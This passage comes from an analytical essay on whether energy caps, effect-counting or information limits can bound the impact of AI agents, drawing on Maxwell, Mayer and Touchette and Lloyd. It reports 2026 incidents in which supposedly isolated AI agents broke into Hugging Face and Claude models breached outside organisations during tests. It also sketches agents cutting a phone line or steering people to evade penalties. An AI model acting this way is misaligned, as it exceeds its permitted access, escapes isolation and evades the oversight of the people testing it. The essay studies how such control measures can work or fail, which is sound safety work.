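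The theorem doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a ministry makes ten decisions a day, each with an impact of 1,000, and all of them take effect, for a score of 10,000. An AI makes a million decisions a day with an impact of 1 each, and half take effect without real review, for a score of 500,000. Even if none of its decisions is hard enough to reverse to count as irreversible, and it has no critical resources and no way of expanding itself, it scores fifty times as high as the ministry. The proof considers only the areas that matter for human control, but the conditions already deny the AI authority there. The boundaries may still be sensible rules, but the protection comes from the list of forbidden powers, which somebody has to write.

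If the designer scores impact by money moved, the two invoice emails get the same score. Scoring by money stolen requires knowing whose account it is. The boundary on irreversible decisions may not help, because the accountant, rather than the AI, makes the payment. However, Shu and Wei's examples of critical resources include high-trust communication channels, so a strict reading would stop the AI from sending either invoice.

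Shu and Wei say that their model still needs to be calibrated for particular sectors, such as finance or military command. Until then, there is no threshold at which a decision-energy score counts as dangerous.

### Entropy over goals

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) treats the tendency of AI systems towards disorder as an engineering principle, not a physical law. It warns that equating its "intelligence entropy" with thermodynamic entropy would create false expectations of precise measurement.

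Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, makes a bolder comparison. He defines "ethical entropy" as a measure of how far an AI has diverged from its intended goals, and claims to prove that it rises by itself unless someone keeps doing "alignment work". The formula is

$$S = -\sum_i p(g_i)\,\ln p(g_i)$$

where $p(g_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to goal $g_i$. This is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty over a list of alternatives. Its unit here is the nat, and it involves no heat or temperature.

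Fadli also gives the least alignment work that keeps a model stable:

$$\gamma_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\ln N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $\lambda_{\max}$ indicates how strongly its behaviour responds to the parameter change it is most sensitive to. The "work" is the strength of a correction during training and isn't measured in joules. With seven billion parameters and $\lambda_{\max} = 1.2$, the threshold is 13.6. In Fadli's simulations, a model of this size with no correction drifted from 0.32 nats to an average of 1.69, with a spread of 1.08. With a correction of 20.4, one and a half times the threshold, it stayed at zero in all twenty trials.

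This entropy measures how evenly a model is split among its goals, not how far it has strayed from the intended one. A model that pursues the intended goal 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time scores 0.325 nats, about where Fadli's simulation began. A model with the percentages reversed gets the same score.

This also casts doubt on Fadli's second law. Fadli lists specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way the designer didn't intend, as a cause of rising entropy. But a model that learns to cheat every time behaves more predictably, so its entropy falls.

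Calculating the score for a real model would require a complete list of its possible goals and a probability for each. An auditor could approximate this by sorting a thousand of the model's actions by the goal each one served. But an auditor who can do that already knows which actions were harmful and could count them instead. The entropy doesn't reflect which actions were harmful, so an AI that put the thief's account number on every invoice would score zero, the same as one that never did.

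## Why a cheap message can do great harm

An invoice with a thief's bank account number on it takes as much energy to send as a genuine one. The main objection to physical limits on AI starts from cases like this. It applies most directly to a cap on the energy that the agent itself uses. The argument has three premises:

1. A cap must leave room for useful acts, and for most agents these include sending messages.
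2. Some messages that cost no more than the useful ones set off great harm.
3. A capable agent can find those messages.

If all three are true, no workable cap prevents great harm. Suppose a useful message costs $e_u$ joules and a harmful one costs $e_h$. The designer needs a cap $B$ with

$$e_u \le B < e_h$$

and no such number exists if $e_h$ is no larger than $e_u$.

An energy cap would still stop an agent from rebuilding the planet with its own equipment, but any cap high enough for the agent to do its job would also allow some great harms.

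### The spark, the word and the spore

The physics behind the second premise is old. In February 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell read an essay to a club of senior Cambridge men, in which he asked whether progress in physical science favours determinism over free will. He thought the answer depended on the difference between stable and unstable systems.

Maxwell called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later. In an unstable system, such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. He compared instability to standing on a watershed, where an imperceptible step to one side determines which of two valleys a person ends up in.

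In a passage printed posthumously in Campbell and Garnett's *The life of James Clerk Maxwell* (1882), Maxwell wrote that unstable systems each have a store of potential energy that can't turn into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration. Getting it there takes some work, but the amount may be infinitesimally small, and in general it "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that kindles a forest, the word that starts a war, and the spore that blights the potatoes.

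The rock shows why there is no fixed proportion. Suppose a rock of mass $m$ sits behind a lip of height $h$, at a height $H$ above the valley, and $g$ is the strength of gravity. Pushing the rock over the lip takes $mgh$, and the fall releases about $mgH$, so

$$\frac{\text{energy released}}{\text{work done}} = \frac{mgH}{mgh} = \frac{H}{h}$$

Pushing a one-tonne rock over a lip one millimetre high takes 9.8 joules. If the rock then falls 500 metres, the fall releases 4.9 million joules, 500,000 times as much. If the lip is a hundredth of a millimetre high, the ratio is 50 million. Mechanics sets no minimum height for the lip, so the ratio has no upper limit.

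The German physician Julius Robert Mayer reached a similar conclusion after first arguing that a cause equals its effect. In 1842 he based an early statement of the conservation of energy on this principle. If $c$ causes $e$, and $e$ causes $f$, then $c = e = f$, because the same quantity has only changed its form. In 1876 he discussed processes that seem to break this rule in a short paper on *Auslösung* (release or triggering), published as part of *Die Torricellische Leere und über Auslösung*.

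Gerhard Wagner quotes the paper at length in *Zyklos 2* (Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius, 2015), a yearbook on the theory and history of sociology. Mayer's first example is the spark that explodes a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. He wrote that the cause here does not equal the effect or have any quantitative relation to it, and is usually vanishingly small. He did not think this contradicted his earlier principle, because "cause" had a completely different meaning in the two cases.

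A physicist can measure the weakest spark that will ignite hydrogen in air, about 0.02 millijoules, so Mayer went too far when he went on to say that release is no subject for mathematics. But the size of the spark doesn't determine the size of the explosion. Burning two grams of hydrogen releases about 240,000 joules, and with two kilograms the same spark releases a thousand times as much.

Mayer's distinction between two senses of "cause" explains why an energy budget protects less than it appears to. An agent that spends a thousand joules pushing a cart can't give the cart more than a thousand joules. For causes of this kind, limiting the energy spent also limits the size of the effect. Striking a match or sending an email is a cause in Mayer's other sense, so an energy budget doesn't limit how large its effects can be.

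Wagner traces the same distinction through several later German writers. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt noted in 1894 that a slight shock can explode a large quantity of nitrogen trichloride. The energy of the shock is so small that a physicist can leave it out of the equation and treat it only as a qualitative factor. An accurate energy account of an explosion can therefore omit the event that an investigator would most want to know about.

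In 1894, the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband separated two causes of an explosion. One is the nature of the explosive, which chemical and physical laws describe. The other is a particular event, such as a spark. The explosion needs both, and neither follows from the other. A cap on the agent's energy limits only the spark, which already takes very little energy, so a safety engineer would usually do better to work on the explosive.

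### What an email costs

The measured physical impact of an email depends on which part of the process the designer counts. A short message with its routing information might take up 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit for erasing that many bits once is about $2.3 \times 10^{-16}$ joules. That energy would lift a grain of salt by less than a billionth of a metre.

Real networks use far more than this. In *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission*, Aslan, Mayers, Koomey and colleagues (2018) reviewed published measurements and estimated that fixed-line networks used 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte in 2015. At that rate the email uses about two joules. They also found that the energy used per gigabyte had halved roughly every two years since 2000, so by 2025 the email might have used less than a tenth of a joule. Even this probably overstates the energy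 one more email adds, because network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or idle.

Most of the cost now comes from writing and reading.

| Part of the process | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the email's bits once, at the Landauer limit | $2.3 \times 10^{-16}$ J | 80,000 bits at 300 K |
| Sending it over a fixed-line network | about 2 J | 10 kB at 0.06 kWh per gigabyte |
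| Writing it with a median Gemini prompt | 864 J | Google |
| Reading it for a minute on a laptop | 1,800 J | 30 W |
| Writing it with GPT-5, high estimate | 144,000 J | Peters |

The AI's computation uses about 400 times as much energy as the network, and roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$ times the Landauer limit. A future system could therefore write emails using far less energy without breaking any law of physics. Typing the same email for five minutes on a 30-watt laptop uses 9,000 joules, ten times as much as the median prompt.

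None of these figures depends on what the email is about. The thief's account number has as many digits as the supplier's, so the two invoices are the same length and use the same network energy. The AI might think a little longer about one of them, but it could be either one. A cap below 864 joules would stop the forgery, but it would also stop the genuine invoice and the agent's other correspondence. A cap of one billion joules would allow about 1.16 million such emails.

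### Four cases

The second premise is that some messages that take little energy to send do great harm. The following cases support it to different degrees. For each case, I estimate only the energy spent by the person or thing that set off the harm.

 The estimates leave out the electricity that the victims' own computers used.

On 23 April 2013, intruders took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a 12-word message saying that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within minutes the Dow Jones index fell by about 1%, and Reuters calculated that the companies in the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion in value. The agency announced that the message was false, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

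Posting the message from a 50-watt laptop for a minute would take 3,000 joules, about the energy of a rifle shot. A working week of preparation on the same laptop would add 7.2 million joules, enough to drive about three kilometres. But the $136.5 billion figure overstates the harm, because the loss lasted only minutes. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and the people who bought from them gained.

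NotPetya is better evidence because its damage lasted. On 27 June 2017, this malicious program began spreading from Ukraine and made the data on infected computers unreadable. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, Greenberg (2018) reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers.

US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. As a generous estimate, ten people might have worked on NotPetya for a year, each using 200 watts for 2,000 hours. That comes to 4,000 kilowatt-hours, or 14.4 billion joules, which would cost about $600 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sending a 360-kilobyte file to 100,000 computers would add only about 8 million joules. The total is less than a third of the energy needed to smelt a tonne of aluminium.

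In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the attack in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At 864 joules each, writing 70,000 messages would take 60 million joules, enough to drive 27 kilometres.

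That figure leaves out the agents' reasoning between messages, which probably took much more energy. If each of the 1,200 agents used a kilowatt of computing power for three days, together they used 311 billion joules, as much as smelting six tonnes of aluminium. An energy cap set well below that could have stopped them, but it would also have stopped any harmless test that used as many agents for as long.

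The other case from 2026 was smaller. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, several of its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. If a run used as much energy as 10,000 median prompts, it used 8.6 million joules, about as much as driving a car four kilometres.

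| Case | Harm | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|
| False Associated Press message, 2013 | $136.5 billion off share prices for a few minutes | 3,000 J, or 7 million J with a week's preparation |
| NotPetya, 2017 | more than $10 billion | 14 billion J |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | breach of one company, with about 700 agents taking part | 60 million J for messages, up to about 300 billion J with reasoning |
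| Claude security tests, 2026 | breaches of three organisations | 9 million J |

These cases can't show how often low-energy acts cause great harm, because people remember them for the harm. But the objection holds however rare such acts are, as long as some of them fit within an energy budget large enough for useful work. NotPetya would fit within the budget for smelting a third of a tonne of aluminium.

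The cases also show that the trigger's energy is a poor guide to the harm. By these estimates, the break-in at Hugging Face used more than twenty times as much energy as NotPetya, but it is very unlikely to have done twenty times as much damage.

### Large energy, no harm

An activity can also use a lot of energy and do little harm. A desalination plant that makes 100,000 cubic metres of fresh water a day, at three kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, uses about 1.1 trillion joules daily, 75 times the estimate for NotPetya. The water would supply a million people with 100 litres each, and if the plant runs on solar power, its operation does hardly any harm.

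The Ariane 5 that launched the James Webb Space Telescope in December 2021 carried propellant with roughly five trillion joules of chemical energy, more than a kiloton of TNT releases, and the launch hurt nobody. An energy cap that allowed the launch would also allow an agent to write nearly six billion emails, if each email used as much energy as the median Gemini prompt.

Separate energy caps for each job would correct this error, with trillions of joules for the plant and a few million for an agent that answers letters. They wouldn't correct the first error, because the agent's cap must leave it enough energy to send letters, and a harmful letter takes as much energy to send as a harmless one.

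### An agent that sends no messages

The first premise is the easiest for a designer to make false, because they don't have to give the agent an email account. A robot that boils water needs a kettle, a tap and a switch, and a program that plays chess needs only to output a move.

Much of what people want from a capable agent arrives as a message. A contract, a medical diagnosis and a computer program are all text that somebody reads or runs. Christiano's boxed AI, which gives its operators one answer after an hour, still sends that answer, and it would be useless to them otherwise.

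There are several compromises between letting an agent write freely and not letting it write at all. A bookshop's agent, for example, could choose from ten approved replies. It could then tell a customer that a parcel was late but couldn't write an invoice. It would be safer than an agent that writes freely but less useful, since a customer whose question none of the replies answered would have to wait for a person.

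A person could also read every message before it goes out. At half a minute per email, reviewing a thousand emails a day would take 8.3 hours, or one full-time job. Writing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, so the agent would still save nine tenths of the labour. I suspect that reviewing every message is the right choice for many offices.

 

Review works only for harm that the reviewer can recognise. Software could catch the forged invoice, however little energy it used, by comparing its account number with the one on file for the supplier. No such check exists for a true statement that has consequences nobody expected, like the proof in wedrifid's example that leads to a new energy technology.

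Preventing an agent from sending messages also leaves its other ways of doing great harm with little energy in place. A kitchen robot without an email account can tip a pan of oil onto a lit stove. The controller of the desalination plant has to adjust the valve that adds chlorine to the water, and turning the valve too far takes only a few joules, as does turning it correctly.

In each of these arrangements, a rule about what the agent may touch or say provides most of the protection. An energy cap can still help when the agent can't reach any trigger, because only Mayer's first kind of cause is then left, and limiting the energy that goes in limits what comes out. But the designer first has to find out where the triggers are.

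### Stored energy and willing people

A defender of caps can dispute the second premise by pointing out that a trigger does nothing by itself. A spark goes out if there is nothing near it to burn. An email telling an accountant to pay $50,000 does nothing if the company has no money, or if the accountant calls the supplier to check first.

Maxwell thought that the higher kinds of existence had more of what he called singular points, where a small push can have a large effect, and that people had more of them than any simpler creature. But he also wrote that these points are isolated and take up "no appreciable fraction" of the course of a life, so nearly all the time a small push has a small effect.

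The market research firm Radicati estimates that the world sends more than 300 billion emails a day, and almost all of them change very little. The average harm per email must therefore be tiny. But a cap on an AI's impact has to hold in the worst case, and a capable agent that wants a large effect won't choose its emails at random.

Adding physical guards is a better reply. In Maxwell's example, the rock is dangerous because the lip is so low. A one-metre wall in front of the one-tonne rock would raise the energy needed to push it over from 9.8 joules to 9,800, so a cap of 5,000 joules would now stop the agent from starting the rockfall. An energy cap can work fairly well where every dangerous store of energy has a wall around it, because the wall raises $e_h$ above $e_u$.

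Getting past most safeguards on computers, banks and weapons takes knowledge rather than physical force. Suppose a password consists of twelve random lower-case letters, and each login attempt uses two joules of network energy. There are $26^{12}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$, possible passwords, so guessing the right one would take about $10^{17}$ joules on average, more than the energy released by twenty megatons of TNT. A guesser limited to a billion joules would have about one chance in 200 million of finding it.

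Entering the right password takes two joules, the same as entering a wrong one. If the agent can persuade an employee to reveal it, the whole attack takes a few thousand joules. An energy cap therefore adds real protection when the agent has to guess the password, but almost none if it can find the password out.

Maxwell described another way of dealing with triggers when he discussed gun-cotton, an explosive whose behaviour chemists of his day understood poorly. They looked for a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even in long trials that allowed for small irregularities in manufacture and storage. This mattered more to them than predicting when a batch would explode by itself. They worked on the store of energy, the cause that Windelband attributed to general laws, rather than the spark.

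Stock exchanges do something similar. From April 2013, two weeks before the false message about the White House, American exchanges had a rule that halts all trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. The message moved prices by about 1%, so it didn't trigger a halt. The rule applies whatever starts a fall and however much energy that took, so it would limit the damage from a false report, a faulty program or a real explosion.

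The defender can also say that many triggers need people who are willing to do harm. This is true of Maxwell's example of a word that starts a war. In July 1870 the Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador to make it read like an exchange of insults, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later. The telegram would have done little unless both governments had been ready to fight, and perhaps something else would have started the war within the year.

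But people can often carry out a harm without wanting it. The accountant who pays the forged invoice means only to pay an invoice. The traders and trading programs that sold shares in April 2013 were doing what they did every day when bad news arrived. An organisation that runs smoothly has thousands of such routines that a message can start, and it would be much less useful without them. The second premise therefore seems secure, because society keeps many of these routines easy to start so that it can use them for good reasons every day.

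### Finding the right message

The third premise, that a capable agent can find a harmful message, is the least certain. An argument in Mayer's paper bears on it, though he drew a different conclusion. After mentioning arson and people who roll boulders onto railway lines to wreck trains, he imagined a planet that anyone could blow up like a vessel full of dynamite. He was sure that at any time enough people would be ready to do it, even if it killed them.

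The Earth has not been destroyed, so if Mayer was right about people, no trigger of that size has been within everybody's reach. The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. With 300 billion emails sent a day and many malicious senders, any catastrophe that an ordinary person could start with an ordinary email would probably have happened already. Any catastrophe that an email could still start must require unusual skill, access or luck.

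This is reassuring about ordinary people but much less so about a very capable AI, which would have unusual skill. An energy cap can fail even against an agent far weaker than the one Yudkowsky had in mind, which had perfect control over every particle. The people behind NotPetya were skilled but not superhuman.

Maxwell's essay gives a second reason to doubt that an agent could cause such harm on purpose. He wrote that at a singular point, influences too small for any finite being to take account of may produce results of the greatest importance. If nobody can foresee which word will start a war, an agent can't choose it deliberately. Even a very capable agent might be unable to foresee it, because predicting an unstable system requires nearly perfect knowledge of its present state.

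Maxwell immediately limited this doubt. He thought that people's conduct is predictable in crowds, which a statistician can study, and in individuals, on matters where their character is settled. Both kinds of predictability help a sender of harmful messages. An accountant who has paid every invoice for twenty years will probably pay the next one. And if one recipient in a thousand falls for a fraud, an agent that writes to a million people can expect about a thousand victims while using 864 million joules, which is within a billion-joule cap.

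An agent can also cause harm without trying to. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and hit Rosneft, a Russian oil company, which the Russian officers presumably didn't intend. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. An agent that sends many messages can cause harm by chance alone, because even a tiny risk per message adds up, as Shu and Wei argued about decisions.

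The best remaining case for an energy cap may be that it limits planning and repetition. Setting off a harm may take almost no energy, but searching for a way to do it takes some, and so does repeating it. An agent limited to 100 median prompts, or 86,400 joules, can't write to a million people or spend weeks studying a company, but it could still forge an invoice. A cap at this level would therefore lower the risk without setting an upper limit on the harm.

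How much a limit on prompts would lower the risk depends on whether harmful work takes more thinking than useful work. Sometimes it does, as in planning an attack on a well-defended network. But research, programming and medicine also take long chains of reasoning, and people most want capable agents for these jobs. An agent limited to 100 prompts would be safer partly because it couldn't do these jobs.

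A tight energy budget can also push an agent towards triggers. Suppose a farmer tells an agent to clear a few hectares of dry scrub using at most one billion joules. Clearing it by machine would take 100 litres of diesel, or about 3.6 billion joules, so the agent might light the scrub with a match instead. Even if the wind carried the fire to the next farm, the agent would have used only about a kilojoule, a millionth of its budget.

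## Counting the effects an action sets off and the bits it sends

An agent that clears scrub with a match uses a kilojoule, and the burning scrub supplies the rest of the heat. A designer could count the energy released by the fire, and by everything else the agent sets off, as part of the agent's energy use. A designer could instead limit the information the agent takes in or sends out, since a forged invoice differs from a genuine one only in the information it carries.

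### Three messages

Charging for effects works well on fires and falling rocks, where the energy released does the damage. It works badly on messages. Suppose an agent writes three emails, using one 864-joule prompt for each:

- **A flood warning.** The agent tells a town, truthfully, that its river will flood tonight. The 50,000 residents leave in 20,000 cars and drive 50 kilometres. Each car burns 3.5 litres of petrol, or 112 million joules.
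- **A fraud.** The agent poses as a bank and persuades a retired man to send his savings of $30,000 to a thief. He spends ten minutes at a 30-watt laptop, and the banks' computers use perhaps another 2,000 joules.
- **A leaked secret.** The agent tells an employer that a member of staff has a disease she has kept private. The employer reads the email for a minute.

| Message | Energy set off | Mass × distance |
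|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | 2.2 × 10¹² J | 1.5 × 10¹² kg·m, at 1.5 tonnes a car |
| Fraud | 20,000 J | almost nothing |
| Leaked secret | 1,800 J | almost nothing |

The warning scores about 110 million times as much as the fraud and more than a billion times as much as the leak. In mass times distance, the warning scores nearly four times as much as everyone on Earth falling down dead. An agent capped at one billion joules could warn eight households or defraud about 48,000 people.

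Counting effects over a longer period makes the warning look worse. Suppose it saves 1,000 people who would have drowned, and each lives another 30 years. At the world's average energy use, about 75 billion joules per person per year, they will use an extra 2.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. That is a thousand times the energy in the petrol used for the evacuation and 36 times the energy of the 15-kiloton bomb. An agent penalized for everything it sets off therefore has a strong reason not to warn anyone about the river.

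Measuring over a longer period doesn't help with the fraud either. Producing $30,000 worth of ordinary goods takes roughly 170 billion joules, but the thief can spend the money as easily as the victim could, so total energy use hardly changes. If the employer dismisses the woman whose secret leaked, the largest physical effect may be that she burns less petrol because she no longer drives to work.

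### When other people's choices come in between

Each of the 20,000 drivers read the agent's warning and decided to leave, so the designer has to say how much of the driving to count as the agent's impact.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma about whether to penalize an agent for what other people do. If it is penalized, it gains by stopping them, and if it isn't, it gains by getting them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. Suppose a hydrologist asks the agent for tonight's river level and the agent answers. If the agent is penalized for whatever she does next, it gains by cutting her phone line before she can call the mayor. Otherwise, it could persuade her to open a dam that it isn't allowed to open itself.

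The designer could count against the agent only the change it makes to people's likely behaviour. If 40% of the drivers would have left anyway once they saw the water, the energy counted for the evacuation falls from 2.2 trillion joules to 1.3 trillion. As with the contractor's diesel, someone has to predict what the drivers would have done without the agent's action.

Effects that depend on a chain of people are also hard to attribute. Suppose the news passes from the agent to the hydrologist, then the mayor, then a radio station, and the town would have stayed put if any of the four had kept quiet. If we measure each one's effect by what would have happened without their message, we attribute the whole evacuation to each of them, and the total is four times the petrol the cars burned. Dividing the petrol equally among the four corrects the total, but an agent could then reduce its share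 by adding more people to the chain.

English criminal courts have a rule that covers some of these cases. They usually treat a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult as breaking the chain of causation. Under that rule, only the email counts toward the agent's impact in the flood warning case, because the drivers knew the truth and chose to go. The effects of the fraud still count, because the retired man didn't know whom he was paying.

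This is a clear improvement, but the fraud still counts for only 20,000 joules, and the leak no longer counts at all, because the employer knew what he was doing when he dismissed the woman. An inspector also has to check whether the river really was going to flood before deciding that the drivers were informed. The rule depends mostly on the difference between truth and deception, which has no unit in physics.

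### Turner's objection

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), argued that researchers go wrong when they ask how different two states of the world are. He called a physical difference "necessary, but not sufficient" for an event to matter. His counterexamples include losing your keys, failing a critical test and being locked in a room. He would measure the change in people's ability to reach their goals. The fraud and the leak both reduce that ability for someone, while the warning leaves the residents alive to pursue their goals.

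A commenter there objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate this, while a difference between physical states seems easier to compute. Turner replied that he was explaining why people find things impactful and had not yet said what to build. His earlier design used the agent's ability to reach a range of goals as a proxy for people's.

### Weighted joules

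Someone who wants to keep the physical measure can argue that joules need not all count equally. One commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that a useful agent already weights things unequally. Its model of the world gives no weight to the air it pushes aside as it moves, but if people matter enough to its plans that it might want to kill them, the model must give them a lot of weight. On this argument, the designer gets a sensible impact measure without extra work.

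But such a model gives weight to whatever matters for the agent's task. The enchanted broom's model would need to include the cauldron and the water, and would not need Mickey's dry floor. An agent that runs a bookshop has no use for a stranger's savings, so it would give them about as little weight as the air. These weights mainly protect people who can help or hinder the agent.

The designer could choose the weights instead. The score is then

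$$R = \sum_j w_j E_j$$

where $E_j$ is the energy in effect $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Suppose the designer judges the fraud ten times as bad as the nuisance of the evacuation. Each joule of the fraud must then count about 1.1 billion times as much as a joule of petrol.

That weight can't attach to the banks' computers, because they use the same 2,000 joules when the man sends $30,000 to his daughter. It has to depend on whether he knew whom he was paying. It also has to depend on the amount, since stealing $300 takes as many joules as stealing $30,000. If $h_j$ is how bad the designer thinks effect $j$ is, the weight that gives the right answer is $w_j = h_j / E_j$, and so

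$$R = \sum_j \frac{h_j}{E_j}\,E_j = \sum_j h_j$$

Weighting energy by the harm done per joule makes the joules cancel, which leaves the designer with a list of harms and a number for each. A physical measure was supposed to make that list unnecessary. Weights are more useful where the energy itself causes the injury. Radiation protection, for example, multiplies the energy a body absorbs by a factor for the type of radiation.

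### How much control a bit can buy

A limit on information rests on the idea that an agent can't steer something it knows nothing about. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) made this idea precise in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compared an open-loop controller, which acts without measuring the system, with a closed-loop controller, which measures it first. A heater on a timer is open-loop, and one with a thermostat is closed-loop.

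Their bound is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

Here $H$ is the system's Shannon entropy in bits, and $\Delta H$ is how many bits of it the controller removes. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any controller could remove without observing the system. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is how many bits of information the controller $C$ has about the system's state $X$. Each of these bits therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

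Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it. If the controller acts without looking, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks first, it learns one bit and flips the switch only when the lamp is on. The lamp is then certain to be off, so the controller has removed one bit of uncertainty about its state.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof, with $X'$ standing for the system's state after the controller acts:

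1. Take all the cases in which the controller chose a particular action $c$. In these cases it does the same thing as a blind controller that always chooses $c$.
2. A blind controller can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, so $H(X'|c) \ge H(X|c) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
3. Averaging over all the actions gives $H(X'|C) \ge H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
4. Somebody who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X') \ge H(X'|C)$.
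5. Subtracting from $H(X)$ gives the bound, because $H(X) - H(X|C)$ is the mutual information.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the bound with a game. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. *Proof Explained* shows that a blind player cannot remove more than one bit in this game, whatever the starting probabilities.

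| Bits the player sees | Uncertainty left | Bits removed | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Researchers are still building on the result. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* extends it from reducing uncertainty to steering towards a chosen target, and *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) covers physical systems under continuous control.

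The bound is encouraging for chaotic systems. If the uncertainty about a system grows by $\lambda$ bits at each step even under the gentlest available action, a controller has to learn at least $\lambda$ bits per step just to hold it steady, so an agent with few sensors couldn't steer a storm for long.

The weak point is the term for blind control, meaning control by an agent that has no information about the system's state. A fire turns almost any arrangement of furniture into ash. If the contents of a house could be in any of $2^{1000}$ arrangements and all ash counts as one state, an agent that has learned nothing about the house can remove 1,000 bits by burning it. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, and their example of one needs no information.

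Counting the bits of uncertainty an action removes measures harm no better than counting joules does. Putting 100 shuffled books into alphabetical order removes 525 bits. Switching off either a lamp or a ventilator that might have been on removes one bit.

### The password

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much control an agent can gain from an observation. He imagined giving the agent a goal at random and measured its control by how much somebody could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes at will has three bits of control. He conjectured that observing some number of bits can add at most that many bits of control.

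A counterexample involving a password shows that the conjecture is false. Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message, but the message gets through only if the agent also supplies a random 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through per try. An agent that has seen the password gets the whole message through, so observing 50 bits gives it about a million bits of control.

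Even with a one-bit password, guessing succeeds half the time and yields about 500,000 bits of optimization on average, so seeing the bit first adds another 500,000. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that one bit can unlock arbitrarily many, but only where the world is already set up to allow it. Society has many such setups, including bank accounts and the machinery of a modern army.

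The password example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they take the blind maximum over every possible starting situation. In one of these, the password is always the same, and a blind agent that always enters it can overwrite a million bits. The bound here is therefore 1,000,000 bits plus the 50 the agent has learned. It is correct, but limiting the 50 would gain a designer very little.

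*Do-Divergence* proves a bound that does stay small in the password case. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another set $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let $P$ be the probabilities of the outcomes when the agent acts on what it sees, and $Q$ the probabilities when it takes the same mix of actions at random. The theorem is that $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is at most the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. For example, Maxwell imagined a demon that opens and shuts a tiny door so that all the molecules of a gas end up on the right. Each molecule is then twice as likely to be on the right as if the demon worked the door blindly, so sorting $n$ molecules takes at least $n$ bits of information.

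By this measure, opening the lock counts as 50 bits, because knowing the password raises the chance of success from one in $2^{50}$ to certainty. The count depends only on how hard the password is to guess, so it is the same whether the lock protects a diary or a missile.

### Limiting what the agent sends

A designer could cap the bits that leave the agent instead of those that enter it. This would limit some harms that an energy cap allows. Copying a terabyte of confidential files over a network, at the 2015 rate of 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, takes 216 million joules, so a cap of one billion joules would allow it four times. With a cap of one million outgoing bits a day, the copying would take about 22,000 years.

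A bit limit can also protect a password. Twelve random lower-case letters carry 56.4 bits. If the agent may send only 40 bits, the recipient still has about 87,000 possible passwords to try, and a login page that locks after ten attempts would probably keep the recipient out.

A limit on the number of bits sent would still let small secrets through. A "yes" is one bit whether it tells someone that the river will flood tonight or that a colleague has a certain disease. The agent can also send information without adding to the text. For example, if it can reply at any of 1,024 moments, its choice of moment carries ten bits.

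*To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* gives an example in which a doctor asks an AI which of the two existing drugs for a disease to give a patient. The answer needs one bit, but a normal reply spreads it over a dozen words. Sixty characters of text take up 480 bits of storage, so a cap that allows one polite sentence also allows answers to 480 yes-or-no questions. A one-bit cap would allow the answer but nothing else. If one of the drugs would kill the patient, the AI could still cause the death by using that bit to recommend it.

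### Staying close to a harmless model

The post's remedy is to run the powerful AI beside a weaker one that people already believe to be harmless. A program blends the two sets of word probabilities, using as much of the powerful AI as it can while keeping the blend within a fixed distance of the harmless model:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \le \kappa$$

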